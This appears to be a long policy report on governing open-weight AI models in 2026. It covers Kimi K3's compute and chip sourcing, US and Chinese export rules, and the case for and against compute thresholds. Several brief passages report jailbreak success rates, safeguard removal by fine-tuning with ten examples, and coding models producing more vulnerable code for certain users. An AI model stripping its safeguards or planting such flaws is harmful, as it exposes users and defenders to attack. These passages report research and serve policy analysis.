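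If the chips were H200s, they would have been enough to pre-train K3. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 20,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations per second. K3's pre-training probably took 2 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which these chips could complete in 29 to 36 days. The H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of that speed. With 20,000 H20s, the same run would have taken six to eight months.

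Moonshot therefore may not have needed Blackwell chips to pre-train K3, but it may still have used them, since post-training and experiments also take computing power. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company had a way to get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it bought or rented them. According to The Information's sources, neither of the two companies in China had enough Blackwell chips to train K3, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers in different data centres.

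The B300 deal is weak evidence about K3, because it dates from August, after K3's release. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports a price of 432 million yuan, about $65 million, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350 per cent above the American rate. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. Its name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, which would need around three years to pre-train a model like K3.

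### Closing the rental route

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones, and covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule.

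The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than two years to match K3. A company could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but that is a poor way to train one large model.

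Moonshot seems to have been affected. Within days, it dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Hess (2026) had reported earlier that month, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that the company was also looking for chips in Europe.

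The rule applies to open and closed models alike. It matters for open weights because officials cannot recall a model once it is public, but they can use the rule to limit a Chinese model before anyone trains it.

### The American testing exemption

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, partly because they could become global standards built on American technology. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and recommended giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing. In June 2026, after Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review.

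According to unnamed people, White House officials told American AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The administration has not published the framework. Bloomberg's sources emphasised that Chinese models would escape testing. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays American reports that the programme would include only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though the government might ask to test an American open-weight model later if its abilities jumped. Both accounts could be accurate, because a programme limited to closed American models would also exclude Chinese ones.

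Leaving out Chinese models makes little difference to the government, because a voluntary American programme could not make Moonshot submit anything, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, as it did with GLM-5.2. The exemption matters more for American open models, which the government could otherwise have asked to test before release. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October and Amazon published Ergo in December. As the sources describe the programme, the government did not have to ask either company for its model before release.

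Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said around the time of the meeting that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions. He argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's objection

Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models after K3's release, and much of the technology industry objected. Twenty-five companies signed an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". In *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter critical of open frontier models, Zvi interprets the letter as a response to a possible ban on Chinese open models.

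Opponents of restrictions made both a security argument and an economic one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said open-weight models help AI develop over the long term and make it more secure. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, wrote separately to Washington, warning that cutting off Chinese models would strengthen the largest American AI companies and give them less reason to lower prices. Tang (2026) reported this warning in *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

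These groups have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and start-ups want cheap models. But the economic argument for open models is strong. Any company with enough chips can host one if its licence allows it, whereas only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed model. Competition between hosts pushes the price of using an open model towards the cost of computing.

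Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews for open and closed models alike, so the August decision was a setback for him. The best argument for his position is that what a model can do doesn't depend on how its developer distributes it. An exemption for open weights also means that the government reviews only the models whose developers can still correct them. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which supports that concern.

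Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its open competitors faced the same reviews. The harder problem is that an American review could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China. It would mostly delay American open models, and businesses wanting an open model might then choose a Chinese one. Mandatory review therefore improves safety more if China has a similar requirement, or if American models add the most to what attackers can do.

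Zvi thinks people who want to protect open release from every possible restriction are asking for something incoherent, because no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He reads the AI Kill Switch Act as covering only models that a company hosts.

### Discouraging Chinese models without a ban

The administration has mostly threatened Chinese developers rather than penalized them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction companies that had stolen American intellectual property through distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over allegations of such theft.

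In November, officials discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Three unnamed people described the plan to Reuters, whose report NDTV published as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

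The evidence that Chinese models are less secure is mixed. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. But in the same study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so differences in training explain the result better than open release does.

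Other tests looked for hidden bias in the code models write. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to produce code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the American government. Neither finding shows that anyone planted the flaws, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

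Two House committees published their own report on Chinese open-weight models in November. Uren finds it vague about specific security risks and is more concerned that American businesses could come to depend on Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, which would give Beijing some power over those businesses. Open weights limit that power somewhat. A company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it even if China stops all further releases, but it would not get K3's successor.

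### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The House committees want the United States to develop its own open alternatives. American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate on security threats, including distillation, without the risk of being sued for colluding. To help produce these open alternatives, the Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any laboratory that uses the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

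A regular release schedule would address a weakness of American open models. Developers release them voluntarily and irregularly, so a business that builds on one cannot count on a successor. A schedule would also give hosting companies more American models to compete over, which should lower prices.

It is difficult to find models to publish that are good enough to beat Chinese alternatives but do not expose their developers' most valuable technology. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but concedes that the range is narrow. K3 was only about three months behind the best closed models at release, so an American model that beat it would have to be close to the frontier, where evaluators are most likely to find a reason to keep a model closed. If evaluators are strict, the public might get models that few people want, while the laboratories keep their antitrust protection.

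Laboratories could also turn down the trade if they value keeping their weights secret more than the safe harbour. Most don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which anyone with the weights can do without being detected or cut off.

### China's proposed export controls

Xi's July speech did not promise unlimited openness. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi followed his first recommendation, which included the line on open source, with a second to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". China's rules on generative AI likewise require the state to give equal emphasis to development and security. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

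Three months later, the government proposed a way to control releases. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) confirms that the draft covers model weights, along with important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for training and running models. Exporting them would require a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

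- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

Training on data that the government classes as "important" would be a separate reason to require a licence, and training on more sensitive "core data" would lead to a ban.

The compute test is the same as the American 10^26 threshold, and no Chinese model is known to meet it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the range calculated above for K3. The parameter test would affect developers much sooner. K3 has well over 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion. The parameter test is also better than the compute test at identifying China's large mixture-of-experts models. A developer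 could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model, though a high ranking might still bring the model under the rules.

The draft rules would not apply to K3, because they exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

The draft would also cover the transfer of a model's weights but not access through a paid interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American diffusion rule did nearly the opposite by controlling closed weights and exempting published ones. If China adopts the draft, a company with a covered model could freely sell access abroad but would need permission to publish its weights.

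How much this matters depends on how easily companies can get permission. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, including automatic licences. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the result as "immediate approval upon filing". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licences will be just extra paperwork or a new means of control. Even if officials always granted them, they would learn of each release in advance and could later change the conditions.

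One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licensing weights to users abroad. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the duty as unsettled on 20 November. The consultation on the permanent rules closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called them a proposal on 3 December.

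Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The proposed ban on exporting AI that can attack critical infrastructure gave them a reason to be cautious, but Alibaba may simply want to earn more from its best model. Moonshot still released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when the registration duty was already in force, although the model has 800 billion more parameters than the proposed limit.

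## Should compute thresholds treat open models differently?

Open release is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly beforehand, but a weak reason to give it a different compute threshold. Many of the best open-weight models were trained with too little compute to reach the current thresholds, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover small non-profit developers. Some people want lighter duties for open models, some want equal duties, and some want stricter ones. Others think the law should not select models by compute at all.

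### Lighter duties for open models

Some governments treat open models more leniently than closed ones. In August 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told companies that the voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The EU is more lenient towards open models that don't pose systemic risk. Supporters of this approach say that open models are more transparent than closed ones, increase competition and often come from small developers.

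The argument for exempting open models to protect small developers is weak when the threshold is high. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that rules aimed at the most compute-intensive models automatically exempt smaller developers. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could afford $14 million, but an exemption for all open models would also benefit Meta and Alibaba.

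Transparency justifies less paperwork, not less testing, because the released files don't show what dangerous abilities the developer found.

Gomes makes a broader case against restricting access, because few countries have the necessary chips. In one count, China and the United States had 49 cloud regions with AI chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending their data to a foreign provider. But Gomes expects these countries to use smaller models that fit their hardware, and most of those are trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Duties that start at that level would affect them only indirectly, if developers published fewer large models for others to shrink.

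Özcan and colleagues warn that lighter duties for open models could create a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones are released with very little.

### Equal duties

The EU treats open and closed models alike above 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York do the same above 10^26. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants government safety reviews to treat both kinds equally. The main argument for equal treatment is that a model's abilities don't depend on how its developer distributes it.

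Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated version of R1 with few constraints, although the update scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no one was required to check before its release.

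This example supports equal duties but not an equal compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and R1 only 4 × 10^24. Either threshold would probably have covered Opus 4 but not R1. Open developers tend to reach a given capability later and with less compute, so an identical threshold is less strict for them in practice.

Equal duties also have unequal effects, because an open developer must do most of its work on reducing risk before release.

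### Stricter duties or a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues want lower limits on dangerous capabilities for open models because nobody can undo a release. Özcan and colleagues would let models be open in proportion to their demonstrated safety, and most models could still be open. If a model exceeded the safety limits but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, as with the health records in UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

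Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to publish, which would leave most of the world without access to them. That would be a serious loss for the countries Gomes has in mind.

The same concern could support a lower compute threshold for open models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest that regulators could add a roughly tenfold safety buffer to allow for future improvements. They don't limit this buffer to open models, but it makes the most sense for them, because anyone can apply a new method to an open model, while the developer of a closed model decides whether to apply it and can test the result.

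A tenfold buffer would lower the EU's threshold for open models to 10^24 FLOP. That would cover DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. But a training run of that size costs only about $1.4 million. The lower threshold would also cover OLMo 2 32B, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published along with its data and code, so some of the most transparent developers would face duties meant for the most dangerous models.

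To reduce this problem, Heim and Koessler suggest that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to revise the duties attached to it should be. At 10^24 FLOP, a law could reasonably require a notice and a standard set of capability tests before release, and reserve the full systemic-risk duties for models that score worryingly high on those tests.

Stricter American rules would also push some users towards Chinese models that had not gone through the same tests. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models already made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, while American ones made up 36.5 per cent.

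### No compute threshold for individual models

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who headed a research laboratory at the language-model company Cohere, calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that better data and training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. None of the policies that use 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP explains the choice of number. Some known harms, such as models memorising private data, occur far below both thresholds.

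Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones are less convincing. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. Grok 4 is a better example, because it used far more training compute than Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, adds that developers might design their models to stay under a threshold instead of making them safer. It contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, which have a well-established link to harm.

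Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more time, so *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as one above it. But a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute per answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to the compute used for answers. Adding such a duty would be especially awkward for open models, because each user decides how much compute to use and the developer cannot see it.

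Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to mean better text prediction, which tends to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk, but none of those links is perfect. They defend compute as a first filter that picks out the models worth a closer look. Capability tests would then determine which safety measures a model needs. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it early and the company supplying the chips can check it. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold also normally ends up with a weaker model.

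They say Hooker overlooks this limited function. Other laws work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without assuming that every such platform is harmful. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise describes compute as a trigger that identifies a subset of models.

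The two sides disagree mainly about how fast compute is becoming less informative. Both support using other measures. Hooker wants an index that combines several measures of performance, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to add other measures as compute becomes less informative. Heim and Koessler expected a gradual change and thought better post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

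Later developments have supported Hooker's view on the speed of change. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but very likely took less compute. Heim and Koessler put post-training at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in most cases and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, but Erben and colleagues later estimated about 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

A compute threshold used as a first filter can also miss dangerous models, and this matters most for open models. Later tests can clear harmless models but don't correct these misses, because they cover only the models the filter caught.

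### Three tests applied to five models

The table applies the EU's threshold, the main American threshold and California's revenue test to four open-weight models and one closed model, Grok 4. California applies the revenue test only to developers that have already passed 10^26 FLOP, but the table shows the test separately to illustrate what it would do alone.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million? |
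|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About 1.0–1.25 × 10^25 | Uncertain: probably | No | Uncertain |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Probably 2–2.5 × 10^25 | Uncertain: very probably | Uncertain: almost certainly not | Uncertain |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 1.5–4.5 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain: very probably | Very probably |

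No open-weight training run with a known compute figure reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold. In May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* still named Llama 3.1 405B as the largest published open model by training compute. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. The threshold may miss leading closed models too, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

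Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeds the 10^25 threshold depends on how its training compute is counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because people fine-tune the same model many times. By that method, V4 Pro is just under or just over the threshold, depending on whether the compute used for attention is included. Adding post-training, as the European Commission requires, probably puts it clearly over. All of these methods are defensible, and the model's capabilities are the same whichever one is used.

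Kimi K3's training compute is very probably above 10^25 FLOP, but only Moonshot knows how many tokens the model was trained on. OpenAI reported too few chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b to have reached 10^25 FLOP.

The revenue test gives odd results for open models. It would cover OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-120b is by far the smallest training run in the table, but might miss Moonshot, whose K3 is probably the most capable of the four open models. There seem to be no reliable public figures for Moonshot's or DeepSeek's annual revenue. The test covers xAI because it counts affiliates' revenue, including SpaceX's.

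### Thresholds that rise with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030 in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models would then be costly to enforce and would burden many companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

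One solution is to let the threshold rise automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at any given time. If that model is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exempt Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and very probably Kimi K3. A more cautious estimate for Grok 4 is 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would lower the threshold to 2.2 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B would then be covered again, and Kimi K3 could fall on either side. Open developers' duties would therefore depend on Grok 4's training compute, which only xAI knows for certain.

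Hooker proposes a threshold at some percentile of the models released in the same year. The threshold would depend heavily on which models are counted. Hugging Face hosts more than two million, so the top 1 per cent would be more than 20,000 models. A developer also couldn't know its model's final rank until the year was over, which is too late for a decision about publishing weights.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring more small developers within its reach. Raising it makes sense if the main concern is unprecedented abilities, since those should appear first in the largest or newest models. It makes less sense for open models, because their danger depends on whether they give attackers something new, not on how far they are from the frontier.

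Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants frontier models defined by capability instead of compute. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to base the definition on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. The definition would include an efficient model from a small company if it was capable enough. It would also stop two equally capable models from facing different rules just because one of them learned from a larger model. But a definition tied to the frontier could still exclude an open model several months behind, even if attackers had access to no other model as capable.

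### Capability tests before release

Testing each open model before its release is the most direct way to deal with one that is highly capable despite using little training compute. A test of hacking skills measures those skills whether training used 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, and before release the developer can still withhold the weights.

Tests of a model's abilities are hard to do well. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that failing to find an ability does not prove the model lacks it. They also want a first filter that works early, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. The delay matters less for open release, because the danger of losing control of the weights begins at publication. But a regulator cannot thoroughly test every model uploaded to Hugging Face, so it would still need a simple way to choose which ones to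 test, such as a low compute threshold or a few quick benchmarks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a dangerous test result triggers a law, developers have a reason not to look for danger. A law can avoid this by requiring the same tests of every developer above a low threshold, whatever they expect to find.

Testing is expensive for a small developer. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to lead the work of setting risk thresholds and test methods. They suggest as a model the British institute's "safety cases", in which a developer makes precise claims about why a system is safe and supports each one with evidence. A public institute could also run the tests for developers who cannot afford to. Foreign developers could still decline to take part. A government could download and test their models only after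 release, too late to prevent publication but early enough to warn defenders.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. In their example, the rules cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They chose spending because companies change more slowly than training methods, and because legislators can understand spending without learning how to count FLOP.

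Company rules also cover risks that no single model creates. A company might fail to protect a secret training method or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Many small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little compute to train.

The proposal works less well for open models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where one failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast this with medicines, which the manufacturer usually can't make riskier after shipment. An open-weight model is more like a medicine in this respect. Its developer's mistakes after release don't affect the copies people already have, so the main thing to regulate is the model itself at release. Regulating it at that point is even more important because users can modify a model far more easily than a medicine.

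The $1 billion threshold, like the similar test in the FRONTIER Act, would probably not have covered Z.ai or MiniMax in 2025. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later became the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They say their approach would still be necessary, but might not be enough, if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those models. Strict limits on who may possess or use them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They do recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who published the model or where.

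A law can also combine a compute test with a spending test. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes covering a developer only if it has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year. Requiring both keeps the number of covered developers small but excludes every company whose largest run is an open-weight model with known training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could instead require meeting either test. A rule covering any developer above 10^25 FLOP or $1 billion in spending would include Meta, very probably Moonshot, and OpenAI even when it releases a small model.

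### Derivative models

Developers make far more derivatives of open models than any regulator could examine. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 on Hugging Face based on Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Most are harmless, but a dangerous one may take little compute to make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1 per cent is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold at which the EU would treat the modifier as a new provider.

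Removing safeguards can take very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No useful compute threshold, whether fixed or rising with the frontier, could catch a change that small.

A spending rule would miss most people who modify models, since few of them spend close to $1 billion. It would spare large developers arguments about whether an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have these developers report regularly on any dangerous abilities they find in any of their models. That solves the problem of derivatives made within a company, but outsiders make most derivatives of open-weight models.

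Capability tests can account for derivatives if testers run them before release and include the most likely modifications. Testers can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model on dangerous material and measure what it can do. The result applies roughly to every derivative that someone with similar skill and resources could make. It does not cover later improvements like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so a developer publishing weights should leave a margin for progress.

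### Splitting and hiding compute

A developer can avoid a compute threshold without lying. *Beyond Training* lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified in earlier work: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when a model answers. Open weights make the first three easier because they give everyone a starting model. The EU partly prevents this by adding the compute used to train any existing weights to the total of the developer who builds on them. But this only works if the developer can find out how much compute the original model took, and nobody outside Moonshot can find that out for a model such as Kimi K3.

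A developer could also split a large run among clusters too small for a government to monitor. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* studies whether someone could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 16 H100s connected by ordinary home internet. At 40 per cent utilisation, one group would need almost 190 years to do the computation. About 760 groups could do it in three months if the slow connections caused no delay, but they would need some 12,000 chips in total, so splitting the run would hide it but still be expensive.

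*The Closing Window* suggests several countermeasures, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for unusual data transfers. These matter less for open models than for secret ones. When a developer publishes the weights, everyone learns that the model exists and can calculate how much compute each token took. Hiding the training run would only help the developer avoid duties that apply before release.

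The token count is easier to misreport, because outsiders cannot check it against the weights. Even an honest developer may not know what compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute from a training run that failed and restarted, or from learning that continues after people start using the model. They expect different American states to give different answers, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in another.

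A company could also evade a spending rule by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Those tests are less useful against a foreign developer whose accounts an American regulator cannot inspect. For example, reporters have not established which chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, or who owned them.

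Capability tests don't depend on anyone's accounts. A developer could cheat by submitting a weakened model and publishing a stronger one, but a regulator that kept a digital fingerprint of the tested files could check the published weights against it in minutes.
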